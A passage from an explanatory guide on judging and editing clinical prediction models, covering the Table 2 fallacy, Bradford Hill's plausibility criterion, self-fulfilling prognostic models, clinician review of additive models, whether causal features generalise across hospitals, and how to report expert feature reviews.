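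Treatment is the other common reason, as with asthma in pneumonia. The data show the risk that remains after treatment, which can change as treatments improve. Janse and colleagues suggest that diabetes may become a weaker predictor of kidney failure now that doctors prescribe SGLT2 inhibitors, a newer class of diabetes drug. A specialist who trained before these drugs might expect a steeper curve than the one that fits today's patients.

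An unexpected direction is therefore not enough to show that a model predicts badly, though the model may still be unsafe for deciding whom to admit or treat.

### The Table 2 fallacy

In many medical papers, the first table describes the patients and the second lists the coefficients of one regression model. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of reading all of these coefficients as the same kind of causal effect.

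Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke over the next ten years. They assume that age affects smoking, and that both affect the chance of HIV infection and of stroke. To estimate the effect of HIV, researchers have to adjust for age and smoking:

log-odds of stroke = constant + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

Even if this model is correct, its three coefficients measure different things. They are also affected differently if the researchers have missed something that influences both smoking and stroke.

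| Coefficient | What it estimates | If there is an unmeasured cause of smoking and stroke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIV (β₁) | The whole effect of HIV | Still correct |
| Smoking (β₂) | Only the part that doesn't pass through HIV | Mixed with the effect of the unmeasured cause |
| Age (β₃) | Only the part that passes through neither smoking nor HIV | Also biased |

The bias in the age coefficient is the least obvious. Suppose that the unmeasured cause is stress, and that both stress and older age make people more likely to smoke. Among people who smoke the same amount, the younger ones will then tend to be more stressed, because their age made them less likely to smoke. Comparing older smokers with younger ones therefore also means comparing less stressed people with more stressed people, which makes age look less dangerous than it is. Smoking is a *collider*, a common effect of age and stress,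 and adjusting for it creates a link between them. The researchers can't avoid this bias by leaving smoking out, because they need it to estimate the effect of HIV.

Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the effect the model was built to estimate, or fitting a separate model for each question. Under their assumptions, a model for the whole effect of smoking should leave out HIV, and a model for the whole effect of age should leave out both smoking and HIV. The mistake has persisted since their paper. Westreich, Edwards and Van Smeden (2021), in *Comment on Williamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, pointed it out in a large study of risk factors for death from COVID-19, and Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo were still warning in August 2026 against calling a variable "protective" because of its coefficient in such a model.

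Readers can easily make the same mistake with risk functions and importance scores, because these also come from one model that contains all the features. A prediction model is a less reliable guide to causes than the stroke study, since its developers usually chose features to predict accurately rather than to isolate the effect of any one feature.

The fallacy can also distort reviewers' expectations. On the review form, reviewers compare two patients who match on every feature except the one under review. If kidney failure is one of the matched features, the right answer for diabetes in the invented example is "no difference", but a clinician thinking of all the effects of diabetes will answer "more likely to die". When an expected effect is missing or weak, developers should look for a mediator among the other features before looking for a fault.

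### Bradford Hill on plausibility

Hill's 1965 lecture set out nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal. They include the strength of the association, whether different researchers have found it in different places, and whether the supposed cause came first. Plausibility is the sixth. Hill thought it helpful but was convinced that "we cannot demand" it, because "what is biologically plausible depends upon the biological knowledge of the day."

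Hill cites a prize-winning nineteenth-century essay on the misuse of statistics. The essayist wanted an absurd claim for comparison and chose the idea that a ship's passenger had caught typhus from the vermin on the bodies of the sick. We now know that body lice spread typhus. Similarly, when Percivall Pott noticed in the eighteenth century that chimney sweeps often developed scrotal cancer, nobody knew a biological reason for it.

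Hill was willing to accept a cause without knowing its mechanism. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, when one death would have been expected from national rates. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when even one would have been unusual. The refinery had changed its processes in 1923, and no man who started work there after that year had developed nasal cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to conclude that there had been a serious industrial hazard.

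Hill also listed *coherence*, which means that a causal explanation shouldn't seriously conflict with what is generally known about the disease. A clinician who says that a finding contradicts an established fact is making a much stronger objection than one who knows of no reason for the finding. The second objection, which the typhus essayist could have made, shows only a gap in knowledge. A review form should record which objection the clinician is making and, if it is a contradiction, what the established fact is.

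Hill was writing about causes, though, and a feature can be useful in a prediction model without being a cause. An implausible feature that predicts well at several hospitals could be a new discovery or the result of a long-standing recording habit, and the model's predictions could be accurate in either case.

### Tested accuracy against causal knowledge

The philosopher Alex John London took Hill's doubt about plausibility further in 2019, arguing that medicine usually knows too little about causes to overrule a model that has performed well in tests. He wrote that medicine's "knowledge of underlying causal systems is in its infancy" (quoted in Blackman and Veerapen, 2025, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*).

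Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Confident theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. If test results are more reliable than the theories that explain them, the argument goes, then a hospital puts patients at risk when it rejects the more accurate of two models because its features make no causal sense. On this view, the remedy for a problem like the asthma pattern is to use each model only for decisions it has been tested on.

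Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. One objection to London's comparison with drugs is that the results of a drug trial often hold in other places, while a model can stop working in another hospital. At a hospital in Thailand, for example, poor lighting produced many photographs of the retina that a model couldn't grade. Blackman and Veerapen seem right to answer that this concerns how well developers chose their data and tested the model, and that an explanation wouldn't have fixed it.

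The strongest reply comes from researchers who study causal inference. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues write in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) that hospitals generally adopt a model because it predicted accurately in validation studies. But using the model changes who gets treated, and accuracy doesn't show whether that change helps.

They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will live for six months, and then gives radiotherapy only to those with the best outlook. The model correctly predicts a worse outlook for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it than slow-growing ones. The survival figures below are invented to illustrate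 the example.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% (still treated) |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% (no longer treated) |
| Survivors among 100 patients of each kind | 100 | 80 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the model's AUC rises because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups, making survivors easier to separate from non-survivors. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and one treatment that doctors previously gave to everybody or to nobody. AUC can also rise when treatment saves lives. If nobody had received radiotherapy before, and it helped the patients with slow-growing tumours, treating them would also widen the gap.

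In this example, comparing predicted with observed survival would at least have revealed a problem, but only after patients had died. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20% did.

This refutes the claim that a high AUC is enough. It is a weaker objection to London, who also wanted trials that measure what happens to patients before a model goes into use. A large enough trial of this policy should have detected the deaths. Without a trial, somebody has to ask which patients benefit from radiotherapy, and a cancer specialist may well know. That knowledge is causal, but it concerns the effect of a treatment, which trials can measure directly. London's scepticism applies much better to theories about how a disease works. A reviewer who says "this treatment helps the patients you plan to leave out" should therefore carry more weight than one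 who can't see why a feature would matter.

Psychiatrists have recently had a similar argument. Krishnadas, Leighton and Jones, in *Precision psychiatry* (2025), wrote that predictions from models built on associations are rarely useful for deciding what to do for an individual. Seyedsalehi and colleagues called this overstated, because such a model can identify the people at highest risk, who can then be given a treatment known to work on average. If a treatment cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, it lowers a 40% risk by ten percentage points but a 4% risk by only one. Seyedsalehi and colleagues accept that choosing between treatments requires causal methods. Krishnadas and colleagues replied in April 2026 that their critics had confused sorting patients by risk with choosing a treatment for each of them. The two sides mostly disagree about which of these tasks matters more. Sorting by risk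 is a sensible way to allocate a treatment if its benefit grows with risk, but the radiotherapy example shows why that needs to be checked.

### What experts can contribute

Clinicians can supply information that the dataset lacks. They often know the order of events, such as whether an unusual diet came before a disease or was an early response to its symptoms. They know which treatments patients with a given feature tend to receive, so they can say whether a predicted risk describes untreated patients or patients under current care. They can also name shared causes that nobody recorded, such as frailty, which could both lead a surgeon to avoid operating and make the patient more likely to die.

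Experts can combine this knowledge in a causal diagram, where each arrow means that one variable affects another. The diagram for the invented diabetes example is:

diabetes → kidney failure → death

Once the expert has drawn the diagram, researchers can test it against data because, as *Reflection on modern methods* (2020) explains, a diagram implies that certain variables are statistically independent. This diagram has no direct arrow from diabetes to death, so among patients with kidney failure, those with and without diabetes should die equally often. If 28% of those with diabetes and 18% of those without it died in a large sample, the diagram would be wrong or incomplete. Perhaps diabetes also kills through heart disease, and the expert should add that path.

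A diagram can agree with the data and still be wrong. If kidney failure caused diabetes instead of the reverse, patients with kidney failure would still die equally often with or without diabetes. Death rates therefore don't show which condition causes the other, but a doctor who knows which usually comes first can tell. The data may also show no sign of an unmeasured common cause. Seyedsalehi and colleagues stress that causal predictions from patient records depend on the assumption that researchers have measured everything that independently affects both treatment and outcome. Expert knowledge makes this assumption more believable but can't guarantee it.

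### Changing a feature because it ranks high

Treating a model's top features as a list of things to change is the most harmful way to misread it. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a 2024 guide, describes assessing individual predictors as optional, and notes that a modifiable predictor could help with prevention if its link with the outcome is causal. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care*, from August 2026, still warns that predictors may mislead clinicians into treating correlations as targets for intervention.

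In *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a model that predicts whether a bacterial liver abscess will come back. Its nine features include age, diabetes, procalcitonin and fibrinogen, a protein that helps blood to clot. In the training data, patients whose abscess returned had slightly lower fibrinogen (a median of 5.47 grams per litre, against 5.9 for the others), though both figures are above the normal range of about 2 to 4. Trying to raise a patient's fibrinogen for this reason could increase the risk of a dangerous clot, and there is no evidence that it would prevent another abscess. Procalcitonin was much higher in patients whose abscess returned, but it is a marker of infection, so lowering it without treating the infection would probably achieve nothing.

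Zhang and colleagues write that they strictly distinguished associations from "clinical causal plausibility", and they describe their online calculator as a research tool. Yet they write in the abstract that it can help clinicians to "implement personalized interventions". Clinicians could reasonably use it to choose patients for an earlier follow-up scan, which researchers could test in a trial, but it can't show them which of a patient's nine values to change.

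Doctors learned this from beta-carotene, a pigment in carrots and other vegetables. Studies had found less lung cancer among people who ate more of it, so intake would have been a useful feature in a prediction model, and most reviewers would have found it plausible. The Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial then gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than those who weren't.

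## Changing the model and testing whether it becomes more reliable

Once developers have traced a disputed feature to its source, they have to decide what to do about it. A model with more sensible features isn't necessarily more reliable, so they also have to test whether the change helped.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep it, with a note | The clinicians were mistaken, as with urea and bilirubin | The people who use the model never see the note |
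| Correct the data | The value means something else, as with the coma scores of patients with breathing tubes | The hospital's live records still contain the error |
| Redefine it | The feature mixes several things, or its code changes over time | Someone has to keep the definition up to date |
| Constrain its direction | Clinicians are sure which way the effect runs, but the curve has odd dips | The true effect changes direction, as with heart rate |
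| Remove it | It leaks the outcome, or nobody can repair it | Other features carry the same signal |

If developers correct the training data but the hospital keeps recording values the old way, they have to apply the same correction to the live data. Suppose they delete the false coma scores of patients with breathing tubes and retrain the model. If the live record still sends the lowest possible score for these patients, the new model will treat them as deeply unconscious and overestimate their risk.

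A direction constraint prevents predicted risk from falling, or from rising, as a feature increases. This removes odd dips, but it can't add an effect that the data lack. If developers constrained the pneumonia model so that asthma could not lower predicted risk, the best remaining fit to the data would give asthma no effect, which is much the same as removing it.

In an additive model, developers can also change a curve by hand. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, criticise Caruana and colleagues for treating the asthma problem this way. They argue that the asthma term was correct for what the model estimated, which was how likely patients were to survive with the usual hospital care. The model's users, however, wanted to know what would happen if they sent patients home.

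With the invented pneumonia figures, setting the effect of asthma to zero would raise an asthma patient's predicted risk from about 6% to about 10%. The new prediction is safer, but it is still less than half the 25% risk these patients would face at home, and nobody could work out the right number from the hospital's data. It would be better not to use the model to decide whether to send them home.

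### When the signal survives removal

Suppose the developers remove asthma as a feature and retrain the model, but the records also show who has an inhaler. In this invented example, 900 of the 1,000 patients with asthma have an inhaler, as do 100 of the 9,000 others, and inhalers don't affect survival. About 6.5% of patients with an inhaler die, compared with 10.2% of those without one.

The retrained model will therefore treat inhalers as protective, and nine in ten asthma patients will get almost the same low prediction as before. The list of features looks better without asthma, but the model is about as dangerous as it was. Developers can detect this by comparing the average predicted risk of asthma patients before and after the change. They can also check how well the remaining features predict who has asthma.

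Deleting a feature's curve from an additive model without retraining stops other features from taking over its role, but it can distort the model's predictions. If two nearly identical features have weights of +3 and −2, their correct combined weight is +1, and deleting the second feature leaves a weight of +3.

### Fresh patients for testing edits

If a team keeps an edit to a model only when it raises the AUC on the test patients, the team is using those patients to choose the model. Suppose the team tries 20 edits that make no real difference, and each one moves the measured AUC up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 20 will appear to raise the AUC by about 0.019.

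The team should therefore choose its edits using one set of patients, then test the final model once on patients from a later period or another hospital whose data were not used to choose the edits.

### Four hours at Münster

Two years after the reading test at Münster, researchers there had clinicians inspect a whole model. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes an additive model that predicts whether a patient leaving intensive care will have to return, or will die, within three days. The data covered 15,589 stays between 2006 and 2019, of which 891 (5.7%) had this outcome. An automatic procedure reduced 1,423 candidate features to 80 single-feature risk functions and then added five functions for pairs of features.

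Three people inspected the 85 functions: a senior physician from the intensive-care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data systems, and the model's developer. They agreed beforehand on four kinds of problem to look for. The inspection took four hours, or about three minutes per function. They found problems in 33 functions and removed 18 of those functions.

| Problem | Functions with it | Removed for it |
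| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduces unfair differences in care | 0 | 0 |
| Artefact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Nobody could interpret it | 17 | 10 |

Some functions had more than one problem, so the columns add up to more than 33 and 18.

The clearest success concerned partial thromboplastin time (PTT), a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The model predicted a lower risk for patients whose highest PTT in the three days before discharge was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. From the distribution of values, the team realised that the hospital had changed its procedure for measuring PTT in 2019. The dip in risk came from the old procedure for heart-surgery patients and wouldn't hold for new patients, a problem nobody had raised before the inspection. The team therefore removed all five PTT functions from the model.

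The other removals are harder to judge. The team removed two functions for a patient's lowest temperature but kept the functions for median temperature and its trend. If the temperature data were at fault, the remaining functions may have the same problem. The paper also illustrates the removals with a curve for haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) that rose and fell in a way that made no medical sense, but its full list of functions marks the haematocrit function as kept.

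All five pair functions were removed because nobody could work out what they meant for patients. One of them combined age with the variability of the blood's acid-base balance, which doctors don't normally consider together.

Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions were hard. Most functions had at least a partial problem, so the team removed a function only if its problem was clear and affected many patients. As a result, seven functions that contradicted medical knowledge stayed in the model. The team expects that other reviewers would often have decided differently.

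They also report that team members tended to construct explanations for curves without clear evidence. When a curve was hard to interpret, the team was more inclined to trust that the model had found something real. In a safety review, reviewers should trust such a curve less, because it has passed no medical check. A reviewer with three minutes per curve can't look up patients' records, so it would have been more useful to mark the unsupported explanations as guesses and check them later.

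### Did the inspection improve the model?

Because the outcome was rare, Hegselmann and colleagues relied mainly on the area under the precision-recall curve. *Precision* is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and *recall* is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 0.06, and a perfect model would score 1. When the final model flagged half of the patients who returned or died, its precision was 0.111, so about eight in nine of the patients it flagged did not have the outcome.

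| Model | Precision-recall area | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 single-feature functions | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.681 ± 0.026 |
| All 85, including five pairs | 0.113 ± 0.018 | 0.646 ± 0.010 |
| Final 67, after inspection | 0.119 ± 0.020 | 0.680 ± 0.025 |

The researchers conclude that inspection improved performance on held-out data, which they take as a sign that the model will generalise better. But performance improved only in comparison with the 85-function model. The pair functions had made the model worse, and the training program fits them after the single-feature functions, so deleting them should roughly restore the 80-function model. The developers could have found this improvement without clinicians by checking whether the pairs helped.

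The clinicians' medical judgement added one change, the removal of 13 single-feature functions. Between the first and last rows, the precision-recall area fell from 0.130 to 0.119, while the AUC hardly changed. Both differences are well within the variation the researchers report. With 891 outcomes over 14 years, a typical year has only about 64, which makes the AUC for one year uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction. The results don't support the claimed gain, but there is no good evidence of harm either.

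The held-out data came from the most recent year, apparently 2019, when the hospital was already using the new PTT procedure. Removing the PTT functions should therefore have helped. Perhaps it did and the other removals cancelled the benefit, but the study doesn't report the effect of each removal.

Hegselmann and colleagues also tested their approach on intensive-care records from Boston, where the model had an AUC of 0.760 after they retrained it on the Boston data. The result shows that the chosen features are also useful in Boston, but not that the curves learned and inspected in Münster would work there.

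### Turning expectations into constraints

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, first asked clinicians for their expectations, then built them into the model. They used American records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer with surgery or radiotherapy. The model predicted from 23 features whether a patient would be alive ten years later, and 74.9% of the men were.

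Five clinicians answered a survey about how an increase in each feature would change a patient's chance of survival if the other features stayed the same. If most of them expected a feature always to affect survival in the same direction, the researchers discussed it with their main clinical collaborator. They chose nine features for which an increase should never raise predicted survival: age, other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, two grades of how abnormal the tumour cells look, and PSA (a blood marker of prostate cancer).

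The unconstrained model broke these expectations. For example, its predicted survival sometimes rose as the tumour stage got worse, even at stages with plenty of patients. The constrained model's curves ran in the expected direction, and both models had an AUC of 0.77.

The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 samples of each size. The constraints raised the AUC when there were only 100 or 200 patients. With more patients, they made no visible difference to the AUC, but the two models' predictions for individual patients still differed. The best argument for constraints is that when several models are equally accurate, developers can choose one that clinicians find sensible.

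Vallon and colleagues also reversed all nine constraints, so that the model had to predict the same or better survival with older age, later stages and so on. The model performed significantly worse at every training size. This shows that the wrong constraints can harm performance, but it isn't a demanding test of the clinicians' knowledge. A model that isn't allowed to learn that older patients die sooner can make little use of age, so reversing the constraints probably had much the same effect as deleting nine of the most useful features. Reversing only the expectations on which the clinicians disagreed would have been more informative.

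The study then tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model from its explanations. Six clinicians each compared 36 pairs of SHAP charts, making 216 comparisons in all. Each pair showed the five features most important to each model's prediction for the same patient. The clinicians chose the prediction they thought was better, without knowing how the models differed.

Clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two models' SHAP values were further apart. Each extra unit of distance multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.34 (p = 0.031), and the average distance was about 5. Yet overall they chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval, 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident whichever model they chose.

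Vallon and colleagues see the trend as early evidence that clinicians' preferences could guide training. That seems optimistic, because a team following these preferences would have picked the unconstrained model slightly more often. A chart for one patient is also a poor way to reveal this kind of fault, because a patient has only one tumour stage and the fault is a rise in predicted survival between two stages, which is obvious on a curve.

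All the test patients came from the same database as the training patients and were diagnosed in the same two years, so the study can't show whether the constrained model would do better in another country or with today's treatments.

### A sepsis model pruned by four physicians

In *A generalizable and interpretable model for mortality risk stratification of sepsis patients*, Zhuang, Huang and colleagues (2023) did test their model elsewhere. The model predicts death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data. To choose its features, the team ranked candidates by SHAP value, and four physicians reviewed the top-ranked ones and removed any that didn't fit clinical practice. The team repeated this several times and kept the 15 features that came up most consistently.

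| Test patients | Number | Died | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out patients at the original Boston hospital | 5,525 | 16% | 0.84 |
| Same hospital, mostly later years | 15,532 | 11% | 0.87 |
| Hospitals across the United States | 22,617 | 11% | 0.83 |
| One hospital in Zigong, China | 1,198 | 35% | 0.68 |

The model held up well in the United States, but Zhuang and colleagues didn't test whether the physicians' pruning was responsible. They compared the model with standard clinical scores and other machine-learning methods, not with an unpruned version.

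Chance can't explain the fall at Zigong, where the AUC is uncertain by only about 0.03 either way. But the features may not have lost their meaning. The predictions were still roughly right, since 27% of the Zigong patients with a predicted risk of 20% to 39% died, as did 44% of those with a predicted risk of 40% to 59%. The Zigong patients were much sicker on average than those in Boston, and it is harder to rank patients by risk when they are all severely ill.

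The paper reports that the pruned model still predicted higher risk when creatinine was *below* 2, although the patients who died had higher creatinine than the survivors. If this isn't a misprint, the model may have gotten most of its information about the kidneys from urea, so that creatinine reflected something else, such as muscle loss. Physicians who mainly check whether the top-ranked features are sensible could easily miss this odd effect.

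### Do causal features travel better?

Many researchers expect a model built on causes to keep working in new places. In their survey *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024) give this as one of their main reasons for choosing features by their causal role. The idea is that smoking damages lungs everywhere, while the link between a 4 a.m. blood test and death depends on local testing habits.

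In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks, about half of them in health. For each task, they used published research to pick the features that almost certainly influence the outcome, and a larger set that might. A medical practitioner helped with some of the hospital data. Nastl and Hardt then trained models on each set and tested them on a new *domain*, meaning a group of people who differ in some known way from those in the training data.

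| Health task | All features | Possibly causal | Almost certainly causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Readmission to hospital | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature were the most accurate, both on familiar data and in the new domain, allowing for statistical error. The models with possibly causal features came second. The causal models also didn't lose less accuracy in the new domain, except when predicting death in hospital. In that task, the model with five causal features had the smallest loss, but only because it predicted survival for practically everyone. Such a model is useless, but it can't lose much accuracy as long as most patients survive.

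Nastl and Hardt also tried adding features that the outcome causes. For diabetes, these include high blood pressure and heart disease, which diabetes makes more likely. Adding such features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks where they were available.

The differences were sometimes small. For diabetes, accuracy in the new domain was between roughly 82.5% and 83.5% whichever features the model used. That domain consisted of people of a different race, not patients at another hospital or in later years. A model with five features can also be expected to predict less well than one with 7,491. Still, the researchers trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and many more to check it, and found no task in which restricting a model to causes helped.

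Plausible features aren't the same as causal ones, though. A doctor would consider high blood pressure a sensible clue to diabetes, so a plausibility review would keep many features that Nastl and Hardt left out of their causal sets. Definitions of "causal" also vary, since Moraffah and colleagues count direct effects of the outcome among their causal features. Nastl and Hardt's study therefore shows that a team shouldn't remove a feature merely because it isn't a cause, but it doesn't show that plausibility reviews are useless.

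### When an extra feature stops helping

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that the test had not met the theory's conditions. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, the features whose relationship with the outcome changed most between domains included several that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal. That relationship hardly changed for many of the non-causal features. Either some of the labels were wrong, or something unmeasured affected both the features and the outcome.

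They illustrate the point with a simple simulation:

outcome = a × cause + s × b × other feature + random noise

During training, s is 1. In the new domain, s can stay at 1 or change to −1, which reverses the relationship. If a and b are both 1, and the cause, the other feature and the noise are independent and each have a variance of 1, the average squared errors are easy to work out.

| Value of s in the new domain | Error using only the cause | Error using both features |
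| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (unchanged) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (no relationship) | 1 | 2 |
| −1 (reversed) | 2 | 5 |

In this example, the other feature is worth including as long as it keeps more than half of its original effect. If the effect reverses, including the feature makes the predictions much worse. The choice therefore depends on how much a feature's relationship with the outcome will change. Even the effect of a cause can change if it interacts with something that differs between hospitals.

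This suggests asking reviewers whether the relationship between a feature and the outcome would be the same in a hospital that tests, treats and records differently, rather than whether the feature causes the outcome. Nurses and data staff may be able to answer this for a care-process feature even if they know nothing about the causes of the disease.

*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a hypothetical lung cancer example in which a model with causal constraints predicted worse on familiar data but better when the correlations among features changed. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) presents a proof that, under certain assumptions, a model using only causes of the outcome performs best in the worst case. In its experiments on intensive-care patients, however, a version using all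 the variables did even better. The worst case in the proof may be rare in practice.

In November 2026, *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* reported a similar result for predicting how long patients stay in hospital. In one group of patients, the three features that its causal method selected across hospitals' data explained 52% of the variation in length of stay, compared with 74.5% for 21 features chosen for that group and 76.1% for all the available features. A short list can therefore work nearly as well as the full set, but one limited to what several datasets share can leave out a lot of useful information.

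### Merging codes that mean the same thing

The best evidence that clinical knowledge can make a model more durable comes from redefining features. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) studied 21,877 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital that switched to a new record system in 2008. The database stored heart rate under item 211 before the switch and item 220045 afterwards, so a model trained on the old item would have no heart rate data from the new records.

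The researchers used expert knowledge to merge 181 such items into 68 clinical concepts, for example by combining three ways of measuring blood sugar and converting them to the same unit. They trained models on all the data up to a given year to predict death in intensive care, and tested them on the next year's data. The table shows the largest fall in AUC from the first test year to any later one.

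| Model | Original items | Merged concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for time series) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network that tracks missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Merging the items helped every model and worked better than automatic ways of grouping or compressing them. The random forest's average AUC over the test years also rose, from 0.76 to 0.85.

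Reviewing feature names would not have revealed this problem, because "heart rate" looks equally sensible under either item number. The experts improved the model by recognizing which items measured the same thing rather than by rejecting implausible ones. The study covers only one hospital and one unusually abrupt change, and the researchers note that another record system would need its own mapping.

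Ordinary testing would not have revealed it either. When Nestor and colleagues pooled all the years before splitting the patients into training and test sets, the random forest trained on the original items had an AUC of 0.82. The training data then included patients from after the switch, whose records a team building a model in 2007 could not have had.

### What only new data can show

Lasko and colleagues argue that developers should expect a clinical model to perform worse at a new hospital or at the same hospital in later years. The table lists some of their reasons, with a judgement of how far a plausibility review could help.

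| Reason for failure | Could reviewers notice? | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model learned chance patterns | Rarely | Test on held-out patients |
| A feature leaks the outcome | Sometimes | Run the model on live data, using only what is available at the time |
| The new hospital defines or codes something differently | Only if its own staff take part | Compare each variable's values at both hospitals |
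| The causes of the disease are more or less common there | No | Compare predicted with observed risk there |
| Staff test or record differently | They may suspect it | Measure the model's performance there |

Some of these differences are subtle. Two hospitals can use the same standard coding system for laboratory tests and still give equivalent tests different codes. A sepsis model from Epic, a company that makes hospital record systems, performed worse in an outside test partly because the testers had defined sepsis more carefully, which no one could have discovered by looking at the model's features.

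A model's features can also be clinically sound even when its predictions depend mostly on which values are missing. In one analysis in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, the individual clinical predictors of an injury had AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.81. The full model did better mainly because patients with and without the injury had different values missing from their records. Its predictions reflected how staff had collected the data rather than who was at risk, so it would probably fail wherever staff collected both groups' data in the same way.

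One response would be to remove everything that varies between hospitals. Lasko and colleagues warn that this could be disastrous for accuracy, because much of the information in medical records depends on local practice. They point out that human experts use such information too. A radiologist, for example, wants to know who ordered a scan and why, as well as what it shows.

New data can show how much an edit worsens a model's predictions and how much it improves them. The developers test the model from before the review and the edited model on the same new patients, without changing either. The AUCs in this table are invented.

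| Model | Same hospital and years | Same hospital, later years | Another hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the review | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| After the review | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

These results would justify the edits for a model that will be used in other hospitals, even though the edits slightly lower the AUC at the original hospital. None of the Münster, prostate and sepsis studies made this comparison. Expert-Augmented Machine Learning came closer, reporting that dropping the most disputed rules raised the AUC on later patients from the same hospital.

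The developers should compare predicted with observed risk as well. If a model doubled every patient's predicted risk, its AUC would stay the same, but far more patients would cross a treatment threshold. The test also needs enough patients with the outcome to detect a difference between the two versions, so a small hospital may have to collect several years of data or pool its data with other hospitals.

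A model may need editing even if it predicts well at another hospital. Other hospitals probably also treat pneumonia patients with asthma aggressively, so the original pneumonia model could have passed an external test with its most dangerous pattern intact. Researchers need a trial to find out what happens when the model changes who gets treated.

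## Reporting a review and judging someone else's

Most people who need to know whether a model's features are sound won't run a review themselves. They will read a sentence such as "experts confirmed the features were clinically plausible" and have to decide how much to trust it, which depends almost entirely on details missing from the sentence.

Readers will meet many such sentences, because explaining a model has become routine. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Explanations appeared in 64 of them, usually as a ranking of features calculated after training. Only 27 reported a test on outside data and only three a prospective evaluation, and the reviewers judged 45 to be at high risk of bias. A sensible feature ranking therefore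 does little to help readers tell good models from bad ones.

Agreement between papers is also weaker evidence when they share data. Age, lactate and measures of kidney function were among the features these studies highlighted most often, but 69 of the 75 studies used versions of the same Boston hospital database. If that hospital's records contain a misleading pattern, many of the models could have learned it.

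### What a report has to state

| The report should state | If it doesn't, the reader has to allow for |
| --- | --- |
| Who the reviewers were, and their ties to the project | Developers approving their own choices |
| What they saw (names, directions, curves or single patients) | Approval of the names alone |
| Whether they knew which features the model used and how accurate it was | Deference to the model |
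| The exact questions and answer options | A question that almost anything would pass |
| Each reviewer's rating of each feature | A careful reviewer losing a vote to two lenient ones |
| Disagreements, with reasons | A correct objection that nobody followed up |
| What the team changed, and what it kept despite objections | A review that had no power to change anything |
| Performance before and after the changes, on untouched data | Changes that made the model worse |

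"Ties" should cover more than employment. A reviewer who helped to choose the candidate features is unlikely to call them implausible. Such involvement may be common. In *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, Dong, Ke and colleagues (2026) examined 190 studies of models for surgical patients, published up to mid-2023. Only 92 reported a feature-selection method, and Dong, Ke and colleagues say that the variables in the others were chosen mainly on clinical expertise or earlier evidence. A report should therefore also list the candidates and say who chose them. Readers also need the list to work out how many known risk factors to expect by chance.

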